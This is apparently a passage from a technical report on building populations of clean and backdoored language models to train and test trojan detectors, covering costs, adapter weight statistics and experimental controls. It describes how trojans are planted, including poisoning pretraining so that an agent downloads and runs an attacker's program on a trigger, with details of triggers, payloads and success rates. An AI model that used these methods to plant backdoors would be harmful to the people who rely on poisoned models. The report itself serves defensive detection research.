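Hu and colleagues attempted a harder task, which was to poison the pretraining text of an agent (a model that issues commands on a user's computer) so that it would download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. The poisoned documents were either sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or ordinary prose that stated the rule. They trained each combination of trigger and document type at three model sizes with three seeds, which made 36 poisoned models, plus one clean model at each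 size. Pretraining the poisoned models took about 34,000 GPU-hours.

Many of the trojans barely worked. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. Even so, none of the 18 models that learned from sample conversations exceeded 6% at the end of training. Models that learned from prose documents did much better with the file-path trigger. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 93%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84%, although they differed only in the random seed. Only four of the 36 models would meet an 80% threshold by this measure, which works out to about 8,600 GPU-hours per qualifying model. None would meet it if success were measured on single attempts, as in the usual definition of ASR.

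The same few payloads recur in other work that trains models from scratch. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models with harmless triggers that make them switch language. Their developers released them publicly, partly so that others could study detection. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives their sizes as 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also uses gibberish and language switching, in its case from English to French.

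This repetition has a practical reason. Souly and colleagues explain that an experimenter can measure both payloads during pretraining, but can measure compliance with harmful requests only after safety training, because a model without safety training tends to comply anyway. A population made from existing pretrained models would therefore have very little variety in its payloads, and it would also mix several architectures. Even at the best-covered sizes, about 600 million and 2 billion parameters, Souly, Zhang and their colleagues together trained only about 22 models with working trojans, and Hu and colleagues' models would add very few. Such models would be more useful for testing a detector trained on fine-tuned models, since they were trained very differently.

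Money wasn't the only obstacle to a proper population. Souly and colleagues' main experiment used 175,000 GPU-hours. At the speed Hu and colleagues achieved, that would produce about 100 models with 4 billion parameters, 50 clean and 50 trojaned, which is enough for one narrow population of the size that Huster and colleagues' detector generally needed.

Populations of small models are easily affordable to train from scratch. *LinMix* describes 1,024 language models with 100 million parameters each, trained from scratch in a total of about 1,800 GPU-hours, or $4,900 at the H100 price. The models have no trojans, but adding poisoned text would hardly change the cost. Training a thousand models with 1 billion parameters each at the study's measured speed would take 233,000 GPU-hours and cost about $640,000. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports 128 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU for each poisoned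 model with 1.4 billion parameters, and only 2,000 GPU-hours in total.

### Writing the trojans and checking that they work

Adapters make the training runs so cheap that the labour of preparing and testing the trojans may well cost more. For each type of trojan, someone has to choose the triggers, define the payload, produce poisoned examples and write a test for success.

TrojAI's evaluators had to do some of this work twice. For the April 2024 round, they wrote the trigger phrases by hand and trained each model to give a fixed response. The models learned the phrases so well that a trojaned model given only "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". A participant could therefore find the trigger by looking for suspiciously confident completions. For the next round, the evaluators used an open Llama model to write a trojaned version of each answer in a large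 instruction dataset. This produced the trojan that adds an advertisement to a correct answer.

Hu and colleagues also had a language model do most of the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 20 technical fields with 500 topics in each, along with 50 styles of document such as forum answers and manual pages. The combinations gave 500,000 different prompts for poisoned documents. They needed a second set of fields and topics for the test prompts, so that a high ASR couldn't come from memorised wording.

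Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than this, and editing the weights directly needs fewer still. One such editing method, BadEdit, plants a trojan using 15 clean samples and their poisoned versions. It often achieved an ASR close to 100% in models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

Every finished model then needs testing, which can take about as much computation as training. Hu and colleagues' test generated 32 answers of up to 256 tokens for each of about 1,000 prompts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the full test could take 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. Repeating it without the trigger doubles this to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁷ for training the adapter. Generation also tends to use a GPU less efficiently than training does.

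A builder can cut token use by about 99% by asking for one answer to each of 300 prompts. If the true ASR is 90%, the measured rate will usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of it, which is precise enough to identify most failures.

Some payloads are harder to score than others. A short program can check whether an answer contains a particular command, but recognising an advertisement or a harmful answer usually takes a person or another language model. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests. Even a simple check needs some verification. Hu and colleagues had a second model examine a sample of the answers that contained their download command, and found that 94% to 98% would have worked, depending on the trigger.

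The builder also has to confirm that each model is still generally competent. In the April 2024 round, NIST stored every model's trigger test results and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Running a detector on the population requires further computing. NIST allowed each detector 30 minutes per model in that round. At that limit, a thousand models would take 500 hours, more than twice the estimated time for training a thousand adapters.

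Human labour depends mostly on the number of recipes, because one script can train and test any number of adapters from the same recipe. A population with four types of trigger and three payloads has 12 combinations. If each took an engineer one week to write, test and repair, the work would take about three months, and the engineer's pay would far exceed the few hundred or few thousand dollars of GPU time. This gives builders a strong financial incentive to make many adapters from a few recipes, even though a detector would learn more from additional recipes.

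## How varied the models are when they share one base

Nearly every affordable population of billion-parameter models starts from a single pretrained base. Sharing a base makes trojans easier to find in the weights, but it narrows the range of suspect models that a detector built from the population can handle.

### Why separately trained networks are hard to compare

One obstacle is the arbitrary order of the neurons, or hidden units. Suppose one layer computes V·f(Wx), where W produces the values of the hidden units, f acts on each value separately, and V combines the results. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

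V·Pᵀ·f(P·W·x) = V·f(W·x)

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. Even a layer with 64 hidden units has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent orderings. A trained network's ordering depends on its random starting weights, so the number in position 5,000 of the flattened list of weights may belong to different units in two networks that do the same job.

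Two such networks usually differ in more than the order of their units. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error, and runs that start from different random weights tend to end in different low-error regions, separated by weight settings with higher error. Fine-tuning starts in the region that pretraining reached and usually stays there. Two fine-tunes of one base therefore have the same unit ordering and differ from the base, and from each other, by fairly small updates.

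TrojAI's evaluators preferred training from scratch partly because the models then varied more, which made the test harder and, in their view, more realistic. The test was harder only for detectors that examine weights; detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger did better on models trained from scratch. The claim about realism is debatable because in the programme's example of an attack, a trojaned copy of a popular open model, the original is public and the buyer can compare the copy with it.

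Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, isolated the effect of the starting weights in an experiment without trojans. They trained two sets of 500 small image classifiers. Each classifier learned 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50. The classifiers in one set each started from their own random weights, while those in the other all started from one network that had made a single pass over pictures of 25 other classes. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell from the weights which classes a network had learned, where guessing is right half the time. It scored 84.4% on the networks with a shared start and 50.2% on the others, so one pass of shared training was enough to make the weights comparable.

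### Subtracting the base and sorting the weights

The linear detector that Huster and colleagues built for TrojAI uses reference subtraction, which replaces each weight with its difference from the shared base model's weight. Subtraction alone does not help a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount and the boundary between clean and trojaned models can shift with them.

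The benefit comes from combining subtraction with rescaling. In a fine-tuned model, the base accounts for almost all of the spread in the weights, so dividing by the standard deviation barely affects how one fine-tune compares with another. After subtraction, the standard deviation measures the size of the update, so dividing by it removes differences in size between updates and leaves their patterns. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on a TrojAI object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 on a question-answering round. It made no difference on the two reinforcement-learning rounds, whose models started from random weights and had no base to subtract.

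For models without a common base, Huster and colleagues sort the values in each block of weights from smallest to largest. For example, (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3), so the order of the units no longer matters. The sorted list describes in great detail how the values are distributed, but not which weight had which value.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
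|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Shared base | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Shared base | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Shared base | 0.98 | 0.81 |

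The unsorted detector sometimes works even on models trained from random starts. It scored 1.0 on the CIFAR-100 networks and on one of the reinforcement-learning rounds. The trojans there may have shifted most of a layer's weights in the same direction, which would be detectable in any ordering of the weights.

Sorting a model's weights discards their positions, which are evidence when the models share a base. Huster and colleagues describe the resulting loss as slight for fine-tuned models, but two of the AUC losses in the table are close to 0.2. There was no loss on TrojAI's own test set for round 11, so some of the drop may be noise. The question-answering round is a better guide to language models, and its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

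Alignment also affects whether a detector can recognise a trigger it was not trained on. In their experiment on small clothing images, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on models with one of two triggers and tested it on models with the other. The AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63 on unsorted weights and between 0.83 and 1.0 on sorted weights.

### How many directions a set of adapters spans

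A population of adapters has the advantage of shared coordinates, but its members may differ in only a few ways. A builder can measure this by treating each update as one long vector and computing the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ of every pair, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For n updates, an effective number of directions is

D = n² / Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ²

A thousand identical updates give a D of 1, and a thousand unrelated ones give 1,000. If the thousand come from ten recipes, with a similarity of 0.5 within each recipe and 0 between recipes, D is about 39. The calculation takes little compute for LoRA adapters. The inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the trace of (B₂ᵀB₁)(A₁A₂ᵀ), so at rank 16 the builder can multiply two 16 × 16 matrices without constructing the full updates.

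In the largest study of this kind, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined 500 rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B, an open language model, each trained on a different language task. For every layer, they stacked the rows of all the A matrices and applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. They did the same with the B matrices. Most of the variation was in 16 or fewer directions per layer.

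They then rebuilt nine adapters using only directions extracted from other adapters and compared the results by Rouge-L, which measures how closely a model's answers match reference answers.

| Adapters used to find the directions | Rouge-L of the rebuilt adapters |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, for comparison | 73.7 |

Each adapter after the first 250 added very little. For ordinary tasks, the first few hundred adapters therefore contain most of what is needed to rebuild a new one. The scores measure only ordinary tasks, so it is unknown whether a trojan would survive the rebuilding.

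The small number of directions may partly reflect how people train adapters. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on classification and on summarisation. The A matrices for the two tasks were very similar when both runs used the same random seed, but A matrices from runs with different seeds had little in common, even when the task was the same. A hardly moved from its random starting values during training, while B changed a great deal and held most of what was learned.

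If all 500 Mistral adapters had started from the same A at rank 16, their A matrices would span about 16 directions regardless of what the adapters had learned. Kaushik and colleagues also point out that many different pairs of A and B have the same product, so their analysis describes the stored matrices rather than the update BA.

The adapters came from a collection that Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built for *Compress then Serve*. This earlier study did work with the products. It looked for two matrices U and V, shared by all the adapters, such that

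BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

where Σᵢ is a small matrix specific to adapter i. An exact fit almost always requires a shared rank equal to the sum of all the adapters' ranks, up to the size of the weight matrix. At rank 16, 256 adapters are enough to fill a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Yet an approximation with a reconstruction error of around 60% did no harm to the adapters' performance. The error was also clearly lower than for random matrices, so the adapters do have something in common. With 100 or more adapters, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues got much better results by dividing them into clusters and compressing each cluster separately.

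The two studies are compatible. A set of adapters has a modest number of directions that matter for ordinary behaviour and many more that matter little. These minor directions are mostly noise for a detector, and they make chance matches with the labels more likely. Compressing the adapters would remove much of that noise, but it could also remove a trojan that affects only rare inputs. A builder who compresses them should check that the rebuilt models still have a high ASR.

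Adapters with unrelated weights can also perform the same task. *VeRA* (2023) freezes random matrices and trains only the scaling vectors between them. Its updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.002 with LoRA updates of the same rank. Two LoRA adapters trained from different seeds should also have nearly unrelated updates, since their A matrices point in different directions. D can therefore be close to n even if the population is one trojan trained a thousand times.

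Seeds and recipes add different kinds of variety, and a population needs both. If the seeds don't vary, a detector that uses weight positions may learn to use only the few directions spanned by the A matrices in its training population, and it could miss the same trojan in a supplier's adapter. Singular values avoid this problem because they don't depend on the update's direction. Varied recipes are needed too, so that the detector isn't trained on the same trojan repeatedly.

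### Adapters and full fine-tuning change the weights differently

A buyer may receive a fully fine-tuned model even if the reference population consists of adapters. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that the two methods leave different structures in the weights, even when the models perform equally well.

They decomposed each weight matrix into its singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, and ranked these by singular value. They did this for the base model and again for the fine-tuned one, with any adapter merged into the weights. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold ε:

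maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

Here yⱼ is the fine-tuned vector and the xᵢ are those of the base. A vector can be dissimilar to every xᵢ, even though together they span the whole space, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only a small component along each of them. Its largest cosine similarity with any xᵢ is typically about 0.06. Training a low-rank update adds a few directions of this kind, and they appear near the top of the ranking if their singular values are large enough.

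The study covered Llama models of 7 billion parameters fine-tuned for mathematics, code and instruction following, and RoBERTa fine-tuned for six classification tasks. Among the ten highest-ranked vectors of each matrix, the LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, while the fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. In the Llama models, intruder dimensions were present up to a LoRA rank of at least 256. In the mathematics model, they were gone at rank 2,048, at which LoRA behaved much like full fine-tuning.

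The number of intruder dimensions depended on more than rank. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, where the builder chooses α. When Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank, higher ranks had fewer intruder dimensions, but when they fixed α at 8, every rank had them. Higher learning rates produced more, as did larger datasets up to a point. The random seed made no difference. Four other LoRA-like methods, including VeRA, also produced intruder dimensions.

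These models contained no trojans, so what follows about detection is inference. A detector trained on adapters may rely on how a trojan changes the few large singular values of BA. A full fine-tuning update can have thousands of nonzero singular values, and its strength may be spread quite differently among them. The detector's features would then be far outside the range it was trained on, and it could give a clean model a high score or a trojaned one a low score. Keeping only the 16 largest directions of the full update would give it the right shape for the detector, but might discard the trojan.

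A buyer who knows the base can use this difference in structure to choose a detector, by counting the intruder dimensions in the suspect model. A large number suggests that the supplier merged a LoRA adapter into the weights, so a detector trained on adapters is a reasonable choice. If there are almost none, a detector trained on fully fine-tuned models is the better choice, unless the supplier used LoRA at a very high rank.

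The studies reviewed in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that LoRA changes a model's predictions less than full fine-tuning does during instruction training, and that its results depend more on the learning rate. A detector that uses a model's answers and was developed on models trained with one method could therefore also work less well on models trained with the other.

### Ways to make a population more varied

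A builder can add variety at several points, from pretraining to the finished weights.

| Source of variety | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Several public bases | Order of units, region of the landscape, often the architecture | Fine-tuning recipe |
| New pretraining seeds | Order of units, region of the landscape | Architecture, text collection, settings |
| Public fine-tunes as clean examples | Task, data, settings, developer | Base |
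| New ranks, learning rates or training methods | Number, size and direction of the changes | Base, trojan |
| Merged or generated adapters | Proportions in which existing updates are mixed | Directions available |
| Directly edited weights | A few matrices | All other weights |

The most obvious step, using several bases, can make a detector worse. Horwitz and colleagues trained a classifier on 350 networks that shared a base, and its accuracy on that family was 84.4%. When they added networks from a second base to the training set, accuracy on the first family dropped to 75.2%. It was 68.6% with three bases and 72.4% with four, even though the training set had grown to four times its original size. A separate classifier for each base worked better than one for all of them. A detector that uses weight positions therefore needs a separate population for each base, and each population must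 be large enough by itself. Summary statistics may transfer better between bases, but this experiment didn't test them.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of the Pythia language model with nine new seeds each, so bases of the same size differed only by chance. The seed determined the starting weights and how the text was shuffled and batched, while the text collection, code and settings stayed the same. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers to individual questions. On two multiple-choice tests, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

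These models would be good for testing whether a detector can handle an unfamiliar base of a familiar architecture, but the largest has only 410 million parameters because computing costs prevented van der Wal and colleagues from training larger ones. They mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but its developers haven't released it. Above a billion parameters, the original Pythia suite is a limited substitute. Its developers trained a second version on text with duplicates removed, which gives anyone building a reference population two bases of the same design.

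Public fine-tunes include choices that a builder would never think to script. They are attractive as clean examples, but nobody can guarantee that they are clean, and a large collection may still have little variety. Kaushik and colleagues collected 177 GPT-2 models from Hugging Face without filtering. Many came from a single account and have names that differ only in a numerical prefix and the software projects involved. These may give a detector little more than repeated runs of one recipe. A builder should count developers and tasks as well as models.

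Changing the training settings takes fewer resources. Rank is the easiest setting to vary, but it may not add much variety. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reports that the scaling factor makes the size of the update depend mainly on α. The results on intruder dimensions suggest that α and the learning rate deserve at least as much attention as rank. Very high learning rates also damage a model's general ability, so a wide range of learning rates will produce some models that no supplier would ship. Including both LoRA and fully fine-tuned models covers the biggest structural difference, but the population then needs enough models of each kind.

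Merging produces new models without training, by taking a weighted average of existing updates. The average lies within the span of those updates, so merging adds no new directions. Sampling adapters from a subspace fitted to existing ones adds none either. Merging can change the singular values a great deal, because averaging ten rank-16 adapters gives an update with a rank of up to 160. If the ten are unrelated and equally large, the average is about a third as large as each of them. A trojan from one parent may then be too weak to work, so the builder has to measure the ASR again before labelling the merged model.

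Direct editing methods such as BadEdit compute a change to a few matrices, usually in the middle layers, and leave the rest unchanged. Subtracting the base from an edited model therefore gives zero almost everywhere, whereas fine-tuning normally changes every matrix it is allowed to change. Edited models add a kind of trojan that fine-tuning doesn't produce, but they would be easy to recognise by the zero differences unless the population also contains clean models with harmless edits.

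### When a single base is enough

A narrow population is a reasonable choice if the suspect model comes from the same base, which is common. Horwitz and colleagues grouped about 250,000 Hugging Face models with recorded origins into families, each descended from one pretrained model. The 20 largest families contained half of the models, and the 196 families with at least 100 members contained more than 70%. At the prices estimated earlier for 7-billion-parameter models, a thousand adapters for each of 20 bases would cost about $11,000 in GPU time. The count dates from 2024 and includes image models, so the figures for today's language models may be quite different. A builder would also have to make new populations as new bases become popular.

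*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, a 2025 collection of image models, supports the same approach. Its developers note that practitioners often work from very few pretrained models and recipes, with only minor variations.

The buyer also has to know the base, and can often identify it from the weights if the supplier doesn't disclose it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a method that uses distances between weights to infer which models descend from which. It was 90% accurate on a collection of 105 models from five families, some trained with LoRA and others by full fine-tuning. The buyer's task is easier, since finding the right family is enough to choose a detector.

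Knowing a model's family may not be enough to isolate the trojan by subtracting the base, because many public models are fine-tunes of other fine-tunes. If a supplier starts from a chat version of the base and the buyer subtracts the original, the difference will include everything the chat training changed, and the trojan's contribution could be small in comparison. It would be better to subtract the closest known ancestor and build the population from it.

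A supplier could also reorder the model's hidden units before releasing it, which would not change its answers but would make a position-by-position comparison with the base meaningless. The buyer can probably undo the reordering by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base, because fine-tuning changes most units only slightly. This matching is harder between networks trained from separate random starts.

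Even with the right base, the population has to resemble the suspect model in other respects, so the builder has to anticipate what kind of trojan the supplier might have planted and how. Huster and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on unfamiliar trojans in TrojAI's round 13, where the models were also fine-tunes of standard pretrained models.

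## Making the clean and trojaned halves differ only in the trojan

If a builder makes the clean and trojaned models in different ways, a detector can separate them perfectly without learning anything about trojans. This could easily have happened in TrojAI's April 2024 round on large language models, where NIST supplied only trojaned models for training and left participants to find clean ones on Hugging Face. A population assembled this way would combine trojaned models from one laboratory with clean models from many other developers, who used different data and settings, and a detector could use any of those differences to tell the two groups apart.

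### How the recipe shows up in the weights

Weight-based detectors often use a few summary statistics of the update ΔW. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the update's overall size. Other statistics describe its shape. If σ₁ is the largest of the update's r singular values, its share of their total is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

For an adapter of rank 16, E is 1/16 if all the singular values are equal and 1 if only one of them is nonzero. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use σ₁, the norm and E. They also use the entropy of the singular values, which falls as the values become more unequal, and the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high if a few are much larger than the rest.

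Longer training and a higher learning rate both tend to increase the norm. AdamW, a common training algorithm for language models, rescales each step so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the current learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over all steps therefore roughly limits how far a weight can move. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the learning rate peaks at 0.0002 and declines over 200 steps, so the limit is about 0.02. Training only the trojaned models for twice as long, or at twice the learning rate, would double their limit. This matters in practice because TrojAI's evaluators found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of training passes.

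The number of training examples, or rows, also has a detectable effect on the weights. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion on different numbers of pictures, with other settings fixed. Smaller datasets produced larger weight norms, which the researchers attribute to faster overfitting. A simple classifier using only the weights' singular values could tell with 92% accuracy whether an adapter had trained on 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures. Adding a few dozen poisoned rows to thousands of others would have a much smaller effect, but it would be the same in every trojaned model.

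A difference in tasks between the clean and trojaned halves can affect every statistic. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean adapters for each base model, 50 on each of eight datasets that range from school mathematics to computer code. They describe the 100 trojaned adapters by trigger and poisoning rate, not by dataset. Unless the trojaned adapters cover the same eight tasks in the same proportions, the detector can partly succeed by recognising the task rather than the trojan.

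All of these trojans also have a similar payload, a fixed output such as "HACKED". The researchers took the strongest direction of the update to one attention matrix and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average, while no such token made the list for clean adapters. A detector trained on this population may therefore have learned to recognise any adapter that keeps producing one string, including a harmless one that signs every answer with a company's name.

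The 1.5-billion-parameter adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* give this suspicion some support. These clean and trojaned adapters perform the same task and produce the same two labels. Statistics based on the largest singular value had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, although entropy did better in some layers. In the population with the fixed "HACKED" payload, E alone averaged between 0.75 and 0.83. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

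| Difference between the halves | Likely effect on the trojaned models' weights | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Larger norm | Same number of steps |
| Higher learning rate | Larger norm | Same learning-rate schedule |
| More rows, same number of steps | Smaller norm, because each row repeats less often | Replace rows instead of adding them |
| More rows, same number of passes | Larger norm, because there are more steps | Replace rows instead of adding them |
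| Different tasks | Different direction, E, entropy and kurtosis | Same task data |
| One fixed output string | Higher E, lower entropy, top direction aligned with the string | Varied payloads, and clean models that learn a fixed string |
| Different LoRA rank | Different norm and number of nonzero singular values | Same rank |

An adapter's rank can affect its detection score more than a trojan does. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a threshold that perfectly separated clean and trojaned adapters at rank 16 flagged every adapter at rank 32, clean or trojaned, and none at rank 8.

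### Matched pairs

A builder can remove most of these differences by making the models in pairs from one set of task data. The builder copies the data and rewrites k rows of the copy, inserting the trigger into the prompt and replacing the answer with the payload. The trojaned model trains on the rewritten copy and its clean partner on the original. Both use the same base model, number of steps, learning rate, rank and random seed.

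*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes the more common approach of adding poisoned rows to a fixed set of 546 clean ones. This is meant to keep the model's exposure to clean data constant, but exposure still falls slightly because every adapter trains on 3,200 rows in total (200 steps of 16). A clean adapter passes over its data 5.9 times, while an adapter with 25 extra rows passes over its data 5.6 times. The same seed also shuffles 571 rows into a different order from 546, so the two adapters see different batches from the start. If the builder instead replaces k clean rows with poisoned ones, the shuffle puts the same row numbers in every batch for both adapters. A builder who wants the trojaned model to keep those k clean rows too can add the poisoned rows and give the clean partner k extra ordinary rows.

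Sharing the seed matters more as the trojan's measurable effect gets smaller. When the study moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, the seed affected the norms more than the poisoning did. In units of 10⁻⁶, poisoning raised one norm statistic by an average of 0.53, while the statistic's standard deviation among clean adapters with different seeds was 2.1. About 125 unpaired adapters in each class would be needed for that shift to be twice its standard error. Adapters with the same seed varied much less, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 judging by their reported ranges, so about 23 pairs would be enough.

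Pairing helps the builder find which weights a trojan changes, and it stops the detector from using differences in training recipe to tell the halves apart. But the buyer receives a suspect model without a clean partner, so pairing can't remove the variation between seeds from the suspect's score.

Even well-matched pairs can differ in small ways besides the trojan. If the trojan inserts an advertisement, the answers get longer, so the trojaned model trains on more tokens. The trigger's words may also appear only in the trojaned model's data. To avoid this, the builder can add those words to both datasets, in another order or in separate prompts, with ordinary answers. TrojAI's evaluators did something similar in the training data for their trojaned image classifiers. They added misplaced or ineffective triggers to some images and left the labels unchanged, which forced the models to learn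 the exact condition that activates the trojan.

### Clean models that learned a harmless rule

Even when the models in each pair differ only in the trojan, every trojaned model has learned a conditional rule and no clean partner has. Many clean models on a hub have learned such rules too. A customer-service model might add a safety notice to medical questions, or answer in a table when the prompt contains a certain header. A detector that flags every conditional rule would score perfectly on the pairs but raise false alarms on these models.

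The remedy is to train some of the clean models on a harmless rule, with the same number of rewritten rows. Suppose a detector recognises conditional rules perfectly but can't tell a harmless one from a trojan. If a share h of the clean models has a harmless rule, its AUC is

AUC = 1 − h/2

If no clean models have a harmless rule, this detector has an AUC of 1.0. If half of them have a harmless rule, its AUC is still 0.75. The builder should also calculate an AUC that compares the trojaned models with only the clean models that have a harmless rule, where this detector would score 0.5.

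Such controls could also help explain an odd result in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Three of the 1.5-billion-parameter adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned rows, had an ASR of at most 1.7%, no higher than a clean adapter's, but their norm statistic was higher than that of all four clean adapters. The statistic may have detected a partly learned trojan, or it may respond to any few rows that contradict the rest of the data. Adapters trained with equally few rows that teach a harmless rule would help decide between these explanations.

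It is debatable whether a model with a harmless rule is clean, because the rule works like a trojan, with some feature of the input switching the output. Souly and colleagues used a switch from English to German as a payload, but the same switch would be a useful feature in a translation product if the manual described it. It becomes a trojan when the supplier hides it and the buyer would object to it, and neither fact can be determined from the weights. A detector that learns to call harmless rules clean has to judge the payload by its content. It might then miss a trojan that inserts advertisements because it had learned to accept recommendations for further reading.

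The best compromise is probably to use rules that a real product might openly document, and to record the models trained with them as a separate group. A detector that flags these models along with the trojaned ones may still be useful, because a buyer could treat the alarm as evidence of a conditional rule and check whether the supplier had disclosed one.

### From fixed phrases to advertisements

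TrojAI's language-model rounds show how the choice of trigger and payload can create an artefact. The evaluators first used single words or short phrases as triggers, some of them meaningless combinations and others common idioms. A meaningless combination is more likely to attract attention, and an idiom may appear in an ordinary prompt and set off the trojan by accident.

Participants could spot the trojans in the April 2024 round because the models completed their trigger phrases when given the first word, but this showed only that a model had memorised a phrase. A clean model trained equally often on a harmless phrase would probably complete it as readily. A builder could also compute the training loss only on the answers, so that the model is never trained to predict the trigger.

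For the next round, the evaluators kept fixed trigger phrases but replaced the fixed responses with advertisements added to correct answers. The trained models invented new advertisements to suit the question, so they had learned a general behaviour as well as particular strings. The evaluators' modified version of the instruction dataset OpenOrca also suits a matched design, because each poisoned prompt has both an ordinary and a trojaned answer. A harmless control could append a further-reading suggestion about as long as the advertisement.

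The clean and trojaned halves must also have the same mix of training methods. All the models in the April round were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. NIST states that half were trojaned and half clean, and that half were full fine-tunes and half used LoRA. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test set had six clean and six trojaned models. That set is fully balanced only if each combination of label and training method has three models. If all six trojaned models had used LoRA and all six clean models had been full fine-tunes, NIST's description would still be correct, but the rank of the weight update would identify every trojaned model.

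### What acceptance thresholds remove

A builder has to check that each trojan works. In TrojAI's first image round, a software bug left four training models without any trigger, though they were labelled as trojaned, according to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*. Measuring each model's attack success rate before release would have exposed them.

In the April 2024 round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25. It could contain several triggers, and each needed an attack success rate above 0.95. These rules keep out broken models, but they also limit the population to strong trojans. Some detectors that scored perfectly on the official test set did much worse on weaker trojans.

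An ASR threshold can also unbalance a matched population. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 25 poisoned rows gave an ASR of 100% at ranks 16 and 32, but only 52% to 55% at rank 8. A threshold of 95% would reject every trojaned rank-8 adapter, so all the rank-8 adapters left in the population would be clean. It would also eliminate one type of trigger, a longer phrase made mostly of common words, which reached an ASR of only 67% to 90% at rank 16.

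Removing the clean partner of each rejected model restores the balance, but the population still loses its rank-8 adapters. It's better to rewrite more rows and train the rejected model again, along with any harmless-rule control matched to it. Retrying only the failed trojans with more steps or new seeds, while accepting every clean model on the first attempt, would create a new difference between the halves.

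Builders can also choose the strength of the trojan as part of the design. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a round on removing trojans, in which the evaluators aimed for an ASR of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, each within 10%. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on 20,000 prompts and placed the trigger at a random position. Builders who can't train extra models may find weak trojans in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public collection of the models that TrojAI left out of its rounds, but they have to check the metadata for suitable ones.

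### Errors and shortcuts that nobody planted

Ordinary errors can look like a successful attack. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the adapters are supposed to flag malicious prompts, and the trojan makes them let such prompts through. A clean adapter let through 8% of malicious prompts without the trigger phrase and 1.7% with it. The builder should therefore also run every test on the clean partner, with and without the trigger, and count only the trojaned model's excess over the clean partner as the trojan's effect.

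Some clean models have more systematic weaknesses. An image classifier that distinguishes two similar birds may rely on a small patch of colour, and adding that patch to a picture of one bird could make the model label it as the other. Researchers call this a natural backdoor. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, which caused many false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including an example in a sentiment classifier.

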